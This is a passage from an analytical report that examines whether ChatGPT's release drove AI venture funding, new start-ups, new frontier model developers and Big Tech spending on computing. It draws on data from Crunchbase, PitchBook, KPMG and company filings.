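The worldwide Crunchbase figures look better for AI but have the same weakness. Tech Brew reports that AI funding rose from $45.8 billion in 2022 to nearly $50 billion in 2023. Over the same period, total start-up funding fell to $285 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Startups suffer challenging year as funding plummets 38% in 2023* (2024). AI's share therefore rose from about 10% to about 17%, but it would have reached 16% even if AI funding had not grown. The increase was also concentrated in a few companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection AI took about $18 billion of the 2023 total, and all other AI companies shared the remaining $32 billion or so, well below what the whole sector had raised a year earlier.

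Whether funding surged also depends on the baseline. AI Impacts (2023), a research project that collects evidence on AI progress, calculated from Crunchbase data that AI companies raised about $36 billion a year between January 2018 and August 2020, and $87 billion in 2021. From July 2022 to March 2023, a period that includes ChatGPT's launch, they raised money at a rate of $37 billion a year, which is less than half the 2021 figure but close to the rate before the pandemic boom.

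The surge is much clearer within generative AI. Crowdfund Insider reports that generative AI companies took 8% of all AI funding in 2022 and 48% in 2023, even though the total number of AI deals was the lowest since 2017. PitchBook's *Generative AI VC Trends* (2023) counted $23.2 billion for generative AI by 15 October 2023, 250% more than in all of 2022, which implies about $6.6 billion that year. Investors evidently moved money from other kinds of AI, or at least put more of their new money into generative AI. Generative AI funding matters more than total AI funding for a race between developers of large models, because redirected money buys as much computing as new money.

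### Companies supplied most of the early money

Most of that $23.2 billion did not come from venture capitalists. PitchBook excluded the deals that Microsoft and Amazon made with OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, because the money came from the investors' own balance sheets and was partly provided as cloud computing over several years. That left $7.9 billion in ordinary venture rounds, which put 2023 on course only to match what the leading generative AI companies had raised in 2021. City AM's *Microsoft, Google and Amazon flood AI start-ups with cash, outspending venture capital* (2023) reports a similar proportion for a slightly later date, with deals by Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, making up two-thirds of $27 billion.

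These companies had reasons to invest that ordinary funds lack. A cloud provider or chip maker that backs a model developer can gain a large customer. By one estimate, Nvidia backed 35 AI funding rounds in 2023, almost six times as many as in 2022 (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Investors like these already worked with AI developers and could judge models without a public chatbot. ChatGPT could still have influenced them by showing how many people wanted to use such a model, which a private demonstration cannot reveal. The popular account, that venture capitalists invested because a chatbot impressed them, describes the smaller part of the investment in 2023.

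Corporate investors have since become more prominent. Based on the quarterly figures in the accounting firm KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026), rounds with at least one corporate investor made up half of worldwide venture funding by value in both 2022 and 2023, 57% in 2025 and 76% in the first half of 2026. These figures cover all industries, and they overstate what corporations invested because they include other investors' money in the same rounds. The share was the same in 2022 and 2023, so ChatGPT did not immediately draw corporations into a larger part of the venture market as a whole, but their deals with AI developers changed where corporate money went.

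### The large increase came two years later

The wider venture market was slow to recover, according to KPMG's quarterly totals, which use PitchBook data. Total worldwide venture funding fell from $177.7 billion in the first quarter of 2022 to $94.9 billion in the fourth. It rose to $105.6 billion in the quarter after ChatGPT's launch, then stayed between $83 billion and $94 billion for the next six quarters, lower than in any quarter of 2021 or 2022. If ChatGPT raised total venture funding during that time, it did so by preventing a deeper fall.

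Venture funding finally jumped to $133.5 billion in the last quarter of 2024 and stayed near that level through 2025. It rose to $332.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026, then fell to $227.4 billion in the second. For the third quarter, KPMG (2026) reports $170.9 billion across 8,341 deals, about half the peak but still about twice the 2023 level.

Crunchbase counted $510 billion in global venture funding in the first half of 2026, about $50 billion less than KPMG did. SiliconANGLE's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received 43% of that total. According to Reuters, AI's share of funding in Crunchbase's data had reached about 46% by the third quarter of 2025. In the United States, NVCA (2026) reports that AI companies received 82.7% of venture funding in the first nine months of 2026, although total funding fell to $98.4 billion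 in the third quarter.

A few very large rounds account for nearly all of this growth. AltAssets' *AI megadeals helped global VC investment surge to record $330.9bn in Q1* (2026) reports that ten rounds raised more than $206 billion in the first quarter of 2026, over three-fifths of KPMG's first estimate of the world total. American rounds below $100 million have hardly grown. PitchBook-NVCA's percentages imply that they totaled about $94 billion in 2024, $106 billion in 2025 and $51 billion in the first half of 2026, an annual rate of slightly over $100 billion. Founders looking for $5 million have therefore seen little of the boom, even if investors now prefer founders who use AI.

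The headline amounts also overstate how much new money arrives at once. PitchBook-NVCA point out that many of the largest rounds include earlier commitments or money paid in instalments, as with $15 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion round. Companies can't spend later instalments on computing until they receive them.

The American table also helps show whether AI funding came at the expense of other start-ups. In 2023, funding fell by $57 billion for other companies and by $13.5 billion for AI companies, though some investors may still have switched from one group to the other. Over the next two years, AI funding tripled while funding for other companies rose slightly. Most of the increase in AI funding was therefore new to venture capital, unless other companies would otherwise have recovered strongly. This increase is harder to link to ChatGPT's launch because by then investors could see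 several newer generations of models and the sales they brought in.

### Who received a first round

The totals cannot show whether ChatGPT caused any of these changes. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses a difference-in-differences design to compare American venture firms before and after the launch. The data cover 8,208 venture firms and 15,830 first funding rounds between 2020 and 2024. The paper scores each firm's exposure to generative AI by the industries and states in which the firm had invested earlier. A firm had high exposure if start-ups in those markets employed many people whose tasks generative AI could help with or take over.

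After the launch, the average first round from highly exposed investors was about 12% smaller than if it had followed the trend among less exposed investors. The number of such rounds rose by about 8%. Together, these changes imply a fall of about 5% in total first-round funding (0.88 × 1.08 ≈ 0.95), in line with Gupta and colleagues' estimate of a small decline that could be due to chance. These investors appear to have spread about the same amount of money over more companies. Gupta and colleagues' explanation is that experimentation became cheaper, since an investor can test more ideas if each start-up needs fewer staff to test one.

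This is the best available evidence on how venture firms responded, but it does not measure their response to AI companies. An investor in marketing start-ups could count as highly exposed without investing in any company that sells AI. The result is compatible with a surge of investment in model developers, because there are few of them and much of their funding comes in later rounds.

The same study followed 94,789 start-ups that already existed when ChatGPT came out. A start-up whose tasks were all exposed to generative AI became 21% more likely to receive venture funding than the earlier average, and the total it had raised grew by about 50%. Almost no start-up was that exposed. Average exposure was 31%, and start-ups typically differed from that average by 10 percentage points. For two start-ups 10 points apart, the estimates imply a gap of about 2% in the chance of funding and 4% in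 the amount raised.

The gap in money raised opened gradually over six to eight quarters. Exposed start-ups also cut staff within two quarters and produced more code, which suggests that investors were rewarding companies for getting more done with fewer people. Investor excitement would probably have affected funding sooner. However, start-ups raise money only every year or two, so even a sudden change in investor mood would take time to appear in funding totals.

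### More companies, but not more funded ones

ChatGPT could lead people to start new companies in two ways. It writes code, drafts marketing copy and answers legal questions, which makes a company cheaper to start. It was also a signal that AI had become useful and popular, which could attract investors and persuade founders that money was available. Only the second effect fits the claim that a launch drew investment into AI, because a founder who uses a chatbot instead of hiring a programmer may need less investment.

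Studies of new companies mostly find patterns that are better explained by founders using ChatGPT as a tool than by founders chasing venture money. Bena and colleagues report the largest American estimate, finding that exposed industries gained over 20% more new firms. These firms increasingly appeared in places with little venture capital, and their founders put less emphasis on skills in raising money and making deals. Founders chasing a new supply of venture money would probably have gathered near investors. Monthly official data on business applications, which cover small traders as well as technology start-ups, show a much smaller difference of 3.8% between broad sectors with high and low exposure.

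In China the effect was also confined to small companies. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, divided the country into more than 166,000 cells of about five square kilometres each and counted new company registrations from 2021 to 2024. They compared cells where someone had filed at least one AI patent between 2010 and 2019 with other cells in the same city, reasoning that people near AI expertise would be quicker to use the technology. After ChatGPT's release, the cells with AI patents gained about five more new firms per quarter than the others. This adds up to about 51,000 firms a quarter, or 6% of all new firms in China.

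Several checks support a link to AI. In one, Cai and colleagues replaced AI patents with other kinds of patents and the effect largely disappeared, which suggests that the original result did not just reflect lively business districts. The national total is less certain than the difference between cells because it assumes that the comparison cells were unaffected. If some founders registered in a cell near AI expertise instead of one a few streets away, the total is too high.

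All of the increase in new firms came from those with registered capital below 1 million yuan, while the number of larger new firms fell. The effect was strongest where companies needed little outside finance. This again suggests that businesses became cheaper to start, not that investment surged. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so founders there must have used it indirectly, turned to the Chinese chatbots that followed, or acted on the news that such tools worked. The study therefore shows that a launch can affect a country where people can't easily use the product. This is evidence that a launch's visibility matters, but only weak evidence that launches drive investment.

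Kim, Kang and Song (2026), in *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*, looked at an even earlier stage by counting new products on Product Hunt, a website where people announce apps and other digital tools. Launches rose by 40%, from 29,326 in 2022 to 41,169 in 2023. This before-and-after comparison covers all founders and includes the effects of anything else that changed that year. Their more careful test compared solo founders with teams, and found that by 2025 launches by solo founders had grown almost 90% more. Teams, however, took an increasing share of the top rankings. Much of the growth in launches came from products that their makers never updated, and abandoned apps add to the count without competing with companies like OpenAI.

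Venture records confirm that most of the extra companies did not raise venture money at first. According to PitchBook's *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook*, the number of American companies that raised their first venture round fell from 5,392 in 2022 to 4,674 in 2023, and was almost the same in 2024. This decline does not necessarily contradict the 8% increase that Gupta and colleagues found, because their figure is relative to less exposed investors in a shrinking market. PitchBook-NVCA expect more than 10,000 first rounds in 2026, which would be a record, but that forecast includes an estimate for deals not yet reported, so it is not strictly comparable with the older counts.

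Few of the new companies could join a frontier race even with funding, because most of them are customers of the model developers. Bena and colleagues rated how much start-ups that sell generative AI products depend on other companies' models. About 44% depended on them heavily, 51% to a meaningful extent, and 5% only a little.

### New frontier developers

A company that trains its own leading models adds to the race directly. Several such developers appeared after November 2022. The table lists the main ones and the purpose each founder or company stated at the time.

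| Developer | Founded | First funding | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, United States | March 2023 | About $135 million by December 2023 | A "truth-seeking" alternative to ChatGPT |
| Mistral AI, France | Spring 2023 | More than $100 million in June 2023 | Open models from a European company |
| DeepSeek, China | July 2023 | Money from its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer; $7.4 billion from outside investors in 2026 | Research towards human-level AI |
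| Safe Superintelligence, United States and Israel | June 2024 | $1 billion in September 2024 | Safe superhuman AI, with no other products first |
| Thinking Machines Lab, United States | Launched February 2025 | $2 billion in July 2025 | AI that people can better understand and adapt |

Elon Musk's xAI has the clearest link to ChatGPT. In an April 2023 television interview, Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI, criticised the way it trained ChatGPT and promised a rival. He was responding to a product that the public was using and talking about. He might have started an AI company anyway, but he probably wouldn't have made the same complaint about a model that only programmers had seen.

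Mistral is the best example of investors changing their standards. Dowd notes that it raised its first round four weeks after its founding, when it had no product. Its founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta and had strong research records, which investors would have valued in any year. But few companies raise $100 million in their first month, and Mistral did so during a venture slump. By December 2023 it had raised another $415 million in a round led by the American venture firms Andreessen Horowitz and Lightspeed, according to SiliconANGLE. Public excitement plausibly drew the venture money that made Mistral a new model developer, although no study has tested what those investors would have done without ChatGPT.

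DeepSeek followed almost none of that sequence. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips before ChatGPT came out, and it funded DeepSeek from its own profits. DeepSeek first took outside funding in the second quarter of 2026, the $7.4 billion that KPMG records, almost a year and a half after R1 shook the stock market. ChatGPT may have encouraged High-Flyer to set up DeepSeek as a separate company when it did. But DeepSeek became a serious competitor without an investment surge, so a new rival can appear without one.

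Former OpenAI leaders started the last two companies in the table. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with two others and said it would avoid the pressure of selling products until it had reached its goal. Mira Murati, who had overseen ChatGPT's release as chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab. Both companies raised very large sums quickly, and by then ChatGPT had made their founders famous. Safe Superintelligence complicates any simple account of racing, because its founders presented it as a way to avoid commercial competition, yet it added another well-funded team working towards the most powerful systems.

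Later entrants include two more Chinese developers founded in 2023, Moonshot AI and StepFun. According to KPMG, Moonshot AI raised $2 billion and StepFun raised $2.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026. In the same quarter, the British laboratory Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion and Jeff Bezos's Project Prometheus raised $12 billion. By then investors had watched the industry for more than three years, so these rounds are hard to attribute to the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

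Some of the money that followed ChatGPT did not produce lasting independent rivals. A July 2023 update by AI Impacts lists recent investments of $1.3 billion in Inflection, $350 million in Adept AI and $150 million in Character.AI, all founded before ChatGPT came out. In 2024, Microsoft hired Inflection's leaders and most of its staff, Amazon hired Adept's founders, and Google hired back Character.AI's founders, so teams assembled with venture money ended up strengthening the largest technology companies. xAI stayed in the race but lost its independence when SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, bought it in early 2026 for $250 billion.

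## Compute spending and the response of the large technology companies

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft made $155 billion in capital expenditures in 2023, more than twice what all American AI start-ups raised that year. If the launch sped up frontier development by bringing in money, much of that money should appear as extra spending on data centres and chips.

### Why computing matters and why spending lags

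Developers need computing power to run experiments, train models and answer users' questions. Taboga cites estimates that the final training run alone cost $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. A shortage of chips can also limit access to a finished model. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, demand exceeded the company's computing capacity, and it temporarily stopped taking new subscriptions.

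A company that buys chips to run a popular chatbot can often use them to train models when demand is low, or later, once the chatbot runs on newer chips. A consumer product can therefore help pay for computing that speeds up research. In the short run it can also slow research, because running the product uses chips that researchers want.

Adding computing capacity takes a long time. A company has to approve a budget, order chips, find a site with enough electricity, get permits, build the data centre and connect it to the grid. Charles Fitzgerald, who has tracked this spending for a decade on his site Platformonomics, describes the process in *Follow the CAPEX* (2025) as taking several years, with power the scarcest input. Servers for an existing building can arrive sooner, and they make up most of the cost. Servers and networking equipment accounted for about 65% of Alphabet's infrastructure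 spending in the third quarter of 2026, and data centres for the other 35% (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026).

Payment can come even later. The *AMZN Q4 2025 Earnings Release* implies that Amazon acquired about $10 billion more property and equipment in 2025 than it paid for that year. Purchase commitments show spending decisions earlier. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times its planned capital expenditure for the year, although some of that is for inventory and energy.

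### What Google and Microsoft did first

Google and Microsoft changed their products within four months of ChatGPT's launch, much faster than they could have built new data centres. Both drew on work that they or OpenAI had already done.

| Date | What happened | What was already under way |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2022 | The New York Times reported a "code red" at Google | Google had shown LaMDA, its conversational model, in 2021 but had not released it widely |
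| 23 January 2023 | Microsoft announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI | Microsoft had invested in 2019 and 2021, and the Wall Street Journal had reported advanced talks on more money in October 2022 |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announced its chatbot, Bard, for selected testers | Bard ran on a version of LaMDA |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft introduced a chatbot in its Bing search engine | Bing's chatbot ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained before ChatGPT came out |
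| 21 March 2023 | Google began letting the public use Bard in the United States and Britain | |

The evidence that ChatGPT changed Google's plans is fairly strong. Google had kept its chatbot technology mostly to itself for well over a year, then announced Bard within ten weeks of ChatGPT's release. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2024) notes that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, later denied calling a code red. Even so, the timing is hard to explain without ChatGPT. Google may have hurried partly because of the AI version of Bing, which Microsoft unveiled a day after Bard.

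The evidence is weaker for Microsoft. The company was negotiating the investment before ChatGPT launched, and the model behind Bing's chatbot already existed. ChatGPT may have made the deal larger or the search product more urgent, but Microsoft would probably have made the investment and released the chatbot in some form during 2023 without it.

### Did spending rise in 2023?

The table shows capital expenditure by calendar year. Fitzgerald compiled the figures from company accounts, and they include equipment that Amazon, Meta and Microsoft acquired through finance leases, which work much like loans. The 2021 figures for Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are calculated from the 2022 amounts and growth rates in Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX*. The last row shows what the companies had told investors to expect as of October 2026.

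| Year | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $73.7bn | $24.6bn | $25.8bn | $19.2bn | $143bn | |
| 2022 | $67.5bn | $31.5bn | $28.4bn | $32.0bn | $159bn | +11% |
| 2023 | $53.7bn | $32.3bn | $41.2bn | $28.1bn | $155bn | −3% |
| 2024 | $83.9bn | $52.5bn | $75.6bn | $39.2bn | $251bn | +62% |
| 2025 | $134.7bn | $91.5bn | $118.0bn | $72.2bn | $416bn | +66% |
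| 2026 (guidance) | $220bn | $195–205bn | $170bn | $135–145bn | $720–740bn | +73% to +78% |

The research group Epoch AI points out that companies define capital expenditure differently, so published totals differ. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) gives only $359 billion for the same four companies in 2025. The differences don't affect the basic pattern. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* has the same dip, from $159 billion in 2022 to $154 billion in 2023, followed by a jump to $241 billion.

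So total spending did not rise in the first year after ChatGPT. But the total is a poor measure of AI computing in those years because Amazon's figure includes warehouses and delivery vehicles, which Amazon was cutting back on after expanding too much during the pandemic. Its cloud division, AWS, accounted for less than half of its spending in 2023. Amazon's *Segment Information* puts additions to AWS property and equipment at $24.8 billion that year, 10% less than in 2022 by Fitzgerald's calculation. If only AWS is counted for Amazon, the four-company total rose about 6% in 2023, from roughly $120 billion to $126 billion, and about 75% in 2024.

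Microsoft accounted for all of that 6% increase. It spent $12.8 billion more than in 2022, while AWS, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $6 billion less. Microsoft's capital expenditure had held steady at 13% to 14% of its revenue for years, then rose by about 4 percentage points. Fitzgerald uses that jump as a rough measure of Microsoft's extra AI spending in 2023, about $9 billion. This is more than the $5 billion to $6 billion by which American AI venture funding exceeded its earlier trend that year. The estimate leaves out the billions that Microsoft spent renting computing from smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, because rent does not count as capital expenditure.

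In the first quarter of 2023, spending was 36% lower than a year earlier at Google and 6% lower at Amazon, but 24% higher at Microsoft, according to Platformonomics' *TGIF #4* (2023). By the third quarter, spending was up 11% from a year earlier at Google and 70% at Microsoft, but still down 19% at Amazon, according to Platformonomics' *TGIF #28* (2023). The three companies' combined spending went from about 9% below its year-earlier level in the first quarter to about 8% above it in the third.

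The apparent start of the surge also depends on the baseline. Vanguard's totals grew by about 28% a year from 2020 to 2022. At that rate, they would have reached about $261 billion in 2024, more than the companies actually spent, so against this baseline the surge appears to start only in 2025. The baseline is probably too high for AI, since much of the earlier growth came from Amazon's warehouses.

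### What the timing implies for ChatGPT

The general rise in the four companies' spending came in 2024 rather than 2023, which makes it harder to attribute to ChatGPT. There are at least two plausible explanations. The companies may have decided to build more soon after ChatGPT's launch and then waited for chips and buildings. Or they may have held back until they had seen GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, and could tell whether business customers would pay for AI. The launch itself drove the spending only if the first explanation is right.

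Company forecasts favour the second explanation, at least for Google. Early in 2023, after the reported code red, Google told investors to expect flat capital expenditure for the year. It would have known by then about any large chip order due for delivery in the following months. Google was also telling investors about efforts to use its existing machines more fully, so it may have had spare ones, which would have let it devote much more computing to AI without spending more.

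Amazon's cut is harder to interpret. S&P Global (2023) reports that in mid-2023 its finance chief, Brian Olsavsky, was still projecting a fall in total spending, mainly because of lower spending on warehouses and transport. But Fitzgerald thinks that Amazon also struggled to get AI chips after falling out with Nvidia. These figures don't show whether a company didn't want chips or couldn't get them.

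Microsoft's early rise in spending is weaker evidence of a ChatGPT effect than it appears. Amy Hood, its finance chief, told investors in January 2024 that spending had begun to accelerate almost a year earlier, according to a transcript from Insider Monkey. If capacity takes years to prepare, Microsoft must have planned much of what it paid for in early 2023 before ChatGPT's release. This delay helps explain Google's flat year, but it also makes it harder to attribute Microsoft's first increase to the launch. The later increases fit a launch effect better. In April 2023, Microsoft told investors to expect a material rise in AI-related capital expenditure in the next quarter, according to MarketBeat's *Microsoft Q3 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*. By then it was running AI products for a very large number of users.

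Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each raised their capital spending by 40% to 63% in 2024. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* notes that Google took more than a year after ChatGPT's launch to speed up construction materially, even though it already had data centres worldwide and an experienced purchasing operation. Epoch AI estimates that combined spending by these three companies, Microsoft and Oracle grew by 72% a year between the second quarter of 2023 and the end of 2025. Such steady growth over ten quarters looks more like the result of repeated decisions to expand than a single reaction to one product.

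### The reasons executives gave

Executives have mostly attributed the spending to demand from cloud customers. Hood said in January 2024 that Microsoft was adding servers and data centres to meet demand, and a year later the company cited a backlog of signed customer contracts. Amazon said early in 2024 that it would spend more, mainly on generative AI but also on expanding AWS into more regions. In October 2026 it again cited businesses that wanted to run their AI and ordinary computing on AWS.

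Alphabet gave a broader explanation. Its finance chief, Ruth Porat, attributed the rise in spending at the end of 2023 to what AI could do for "users, advertisers, developers, cloud enterprise customers and governments", as S&P Global reports. For 2025, the company said the money would go to its consumer services, its cloud business and Google DeepMind, the research laboratory that develops its models, but it did not say how much went to each.

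Meta is the most useful case for studying consumer demand because it has no large cloud business to share the cost of compute. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said that Meta will have "industry-leading levels of compute", which sounds more like a competitive goal than a response to existing orders. In October 2026 the company told investors that its Muse models were very expensive to run and would become profitable only once they ran more efficiently and brought in more revenue.

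Two executives also said they feared spending too little. On Alphabet's July 2024 earnings call, Pichai said the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. A week later, Zuckerberg said he would rather build capacity too early than too late, given how long new projects take. These statements come closest to expressing a racing motive, but any supplier in a growing market might say the same, since a cloud company that runs out of capacity loses customers even if nobody is racing to build a better model.

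The companies' stated reasons for spending probably understate the role of consumer products. When people use ChatGPT, OpenAI needs more computing from Microsoft and other suppliers, which record this as business from a cloud customer. Executives also have a reason to emphasise orders from businesses, because investors worried about the cost find a signed contract more reassuring than a popular free product. Cloud demand may well have been the immediate reason for most of the spending, but some of that demand came indirectly from consumers.

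### Spending plans after DeepSeek R1

The sell-off after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 was a good test of whether investors' beliefs determine compute spending. If the large technology companies had shared investors' doubts about the need for chips, or had depended on those investors for money, they would likely have cut their spending plans.

The large technology companies increased their spending after R1 came out. Meta announced a budget of $60 billion to $65 billion for 2025 a few days after the release. In early February, less than two weeks after the sell-off, Alphabet announced plans to spend $75 billion in 2025 and Amazon about $105 billion, both well above their 2024 spending. *Big AI Spending Continues to Rise* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, dismissed the idea that cheaper models would reduce spending overall. By the end of the year all three companies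 had exceeded their plans, Amazon by 28%, Alphabet by 22% and Meta by at least 11%.

Microsoft did slow its expansion around that time, but the slowdown began before R1's release. Late in 2024 it delayed some data centres, gave up leases on sites with gigawatts of power and told investors that its spending would grow more slowly. It reversed that forecast a quarter later. Fitzgerald finds the pause puzzling and notes that Microsoft was then renegotiating its OpenAI partnership, which ended up non-exclusive.

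Taboga finds that use of Chinese and open-weight models rose sharply over the 18 months after R1, while use of closed models also grew. Cheaper models seem to have led people to use AI more, which would explain why demand for AI chips held up. The episode also suggests that investors' sudden loss of confidence had little effect on computing budgets in 2025. By the same reasoning, a burst of investor enthusiasm after a launch need not raise those budgets much, unless executives also come to expect more customers.

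### Spending in 2026 and who pays for it

In the third quarter of 2026 the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier and more than they had spent in the whole of 2023. Amazon spent $78.7 billion, Alphabet $51.4 billion, Microsoft $45.2 billion and Meta $34.9 billion. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, up from the roughly $640 billion they expected when the year began. All four expect to spend more in 2027, when Fitzgerald thinks the total will probably reach a trillion dollars.

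Not every company has raised its guidance for capital spending. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) put Microsoft's at $190 billion in April, but by October the company expected to spend $170 billion. Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026) reports that the most recent $5 billion of that cut came because other companies delivered capacity late, and that Microsoft's Amy Hood told analysts "we still have demand that exceeds supply". Dollar figures also overstate the growth in computing when prices rise. *Follow the CAPEX* reports that Microsoft attributed part of its $41 billion in second-quarter capital spending to higher component prices.

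The source of the money is changing too. In 2025 the four companies' operations brought in about $580 billion in cash, enough to cover their $416 billion of capital expenditure. By the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta were each spending more than their operations brought in. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, was $62 billion over the previous 12 months, 70% less than a year before.

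The large technology companies have therefore begun to rely more on outside investors. Alphabet has issued a 100-year bond, and investors offered to buy ten times the amount on sale. Meta owns only 20% of the company behind its $27 billion data centre project in Louisiana. Outside investors put up most of the money, and Meta has committed to pay to use the site. In 2023 these companies could have paid for every chip they wanted, whatever investors thought of AI. By late 2026 a change in investors' beliefs could make borrowing cheaper or more expensive for them, so a product launch that changed those beliefs could affect spending on computing more directly than ChatGPT's launch did.

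## What releases sold to businesses attracted

Anthropic has never had a consumer product to rival ChatGPT, yet by the autumn of 2026 it had promised its suppliers almost as much money as Alphabet had. If selling to businesses can secure that much computing power, an investment surge can happen without a consumer launch. The ideal test would compare releasing a capability to the public with releasing it only to businesses, under otherwise identical conditions. No real case meets that standard, but several are useful.

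### GPT-3's API and ChatGPT

OpenAI first sold a large language model through an API in June 2020. The model, GPT-3, could write passable articles, answer questions and produce simple code. The table compares its release with ChatGPT's.

| | GPT-3's API, June 2020 | ChatGPT, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could use it | Developers whom OpenAI approved, with a waiting list until November 2021 | Anyone |
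| Price | $0.06 per 1,000 tokens for the largest model, after a free trial period | Free |
| What the user did | Wrote the start of a text for the model to continue | Asked a question |
| Early use | More than 300 applications after nine months | 30 million to 100 million users after two months |
| Microsoft's next investment in OpenAI | 2021, amount not announced | January 2023, reportedly $10 billion |
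| Rivals' response within a year | Mostly research models | Public chatbots from Google, Microsoft, Baidu and others |
| US interest rates | Near zero | The highest in 15 years, and rising |

GPT-3 attracted attention mainly from programmers. In July 2020 they posted many demonstrations on Twitter, and Altman responded that the hype was "way too much". Its imitators were mostly research groups. In 2021 a volunteer collective called EleutherAI released smaller open models, Huawei and the South Korean company Naver trained large models in Chinese and Korean, and Google announced LaMDA.

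Model developers raised far more after ChatGPT than after the API. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an analyst profile, records that the company raised $124 million in May 2021 from a group led by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection AI raised about $18 billion between them. Total AI funding followed the opposite pattern. By AI Impacts' count, AI companies raised more than twice as much in 2021 as in a typical year before the autumn of 2020, while American AI funding fell in the year after ChatGPT. But low interest rates were pushing money into start-ups of every kind in 2021, so the API probably had little to do with that rise.

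GPT-3 and ChatGPT differed in many ways besides their release channel. In the years between them, OpenAI trained its models to follow instructions and then to hold a conversation, so ChatGPT's users got a much better system, and they got it for free. The developer model that OpenAI released two days before ChatGPT was closer to it in capability, but the two came out too close together to compare their effects on funding. GPT-3's history therefore shows that most investors did not respond to a business release of a fairly weak model, but it doesn't show how they would respond to a business release of a strong one.

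A developer that sells access to its model through an API also has limited control over the model's visibility, because its business customers can build products for the public. In July 2020 the text adventure game AI Dungeon gave ordinary players access to OpenAI's GPT-3. Jasper, which raised a large funding round shortly before ChatGPT came out, had built its writing tool on OpenAI's models.

### Copilot and Claude Code

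Coding tools are a better test of a strong business product. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, ran on a descendant of GPT-3. Microsoft, which bought GitHub in 2018, told investors in January 2024 that Copilot had more than 1.3 million paying subscribers. In July it said Copilot was already a bigger business than all of GitHub had been at the time of the purchase.

Rivals noticed Copilot early. Amazon announced a competing tool in the same week of June 2022 that Copilot went on general sale. But Copilot needed no funding round, because Microsoft paid for it. Its revenue was also small compared with the cost of AI infrastructure. At the individual price of $10 a month, 1.3 million subscribers would pay $156 million a year. Business customers paid more, but even several times that amount would have covered little of Microsoft's $41 billion in capital expenditure in 2023.

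Claude Code, which Anthropic released as a research preview in February 2025, does more of the work itself. A developer describes a task, and the program reads the existing code, edits it and runs tests. In *How Anthropic makes money*, Morningstar's analyst called it the biggest driver of Anthropic's growth and said its sales passed a rate of $2.5 billion a year in February 2026. Individuals can also buy it, so it is not purely an enterprise release, but like Copilot, it is of little use to people who don't work with software.

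Anthropic wrote in the registration statement it filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, that Claude Code "shifted the market's understanding of what an AI system could do" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). Writers often make the same claim for ChatGPT. Anthropic had an obvious reason to say this when it was selling shares, but OpenAI's behaviour fits the claim. According to Sacra, OpenAI released its own coding agent for the command line in April 2025 and a cloud version in May. OpenAI responded about as fast as Google did to ChatGPT, when Google took about ten weeks to announce Bard. In both cases the rival must have built on work already under way.

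Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. It then took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. The table shows Anthropic's valuations beside its revenue at the time. Each revenue figure is four times Anthropic's sales in the quarter of the deal, or in the previous quarter for the stock market listing.

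| Date | Raised | Valuation | Revenue at a yearly rate | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $3.5bn | $61.5bn | $1.5bn | 41 |
| September 2025 | $13bn | $183bn | $5.5bn | 33 |
| February 2026 | $30bn | $380bn | $18.9bn | 20 |
| May 2026 | $65bn | $965bn | $46.2bn | 21 |
| November 2026 (listing) | $81.3bn | $1,500bn | $67.8bn | 22 |

Between the first row and the last, Anthropic's valuation rose 24-fold and its revenue 45-fold. Investors paid less for each dollar of revenue in early 2026 than they had a year before, and about the same after that. This suggests they were responding mostly to sales, since excitement alone should have made the valuation rise faster than revenue.

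But the sales also depended on investors. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that Anthropic had at times wanted more computing power than cloud companies would supply. Investment helps a company in that position get more computing power and so sell more, and those sales support a higher valuation in the next funding round.

### Who pays Anthropic

Analysts usually put the business share of Anthropic's revenue at about 80%. PitchBook (2026) used that figure in June, and so did Emarketer's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI*. Franzen's account of the filing also contains an 80% figure, but it is the share of first-half revenue from usage-based payments. The match is a coincidence, because some individual developers pay by use and many businesses pay for monthly seats.

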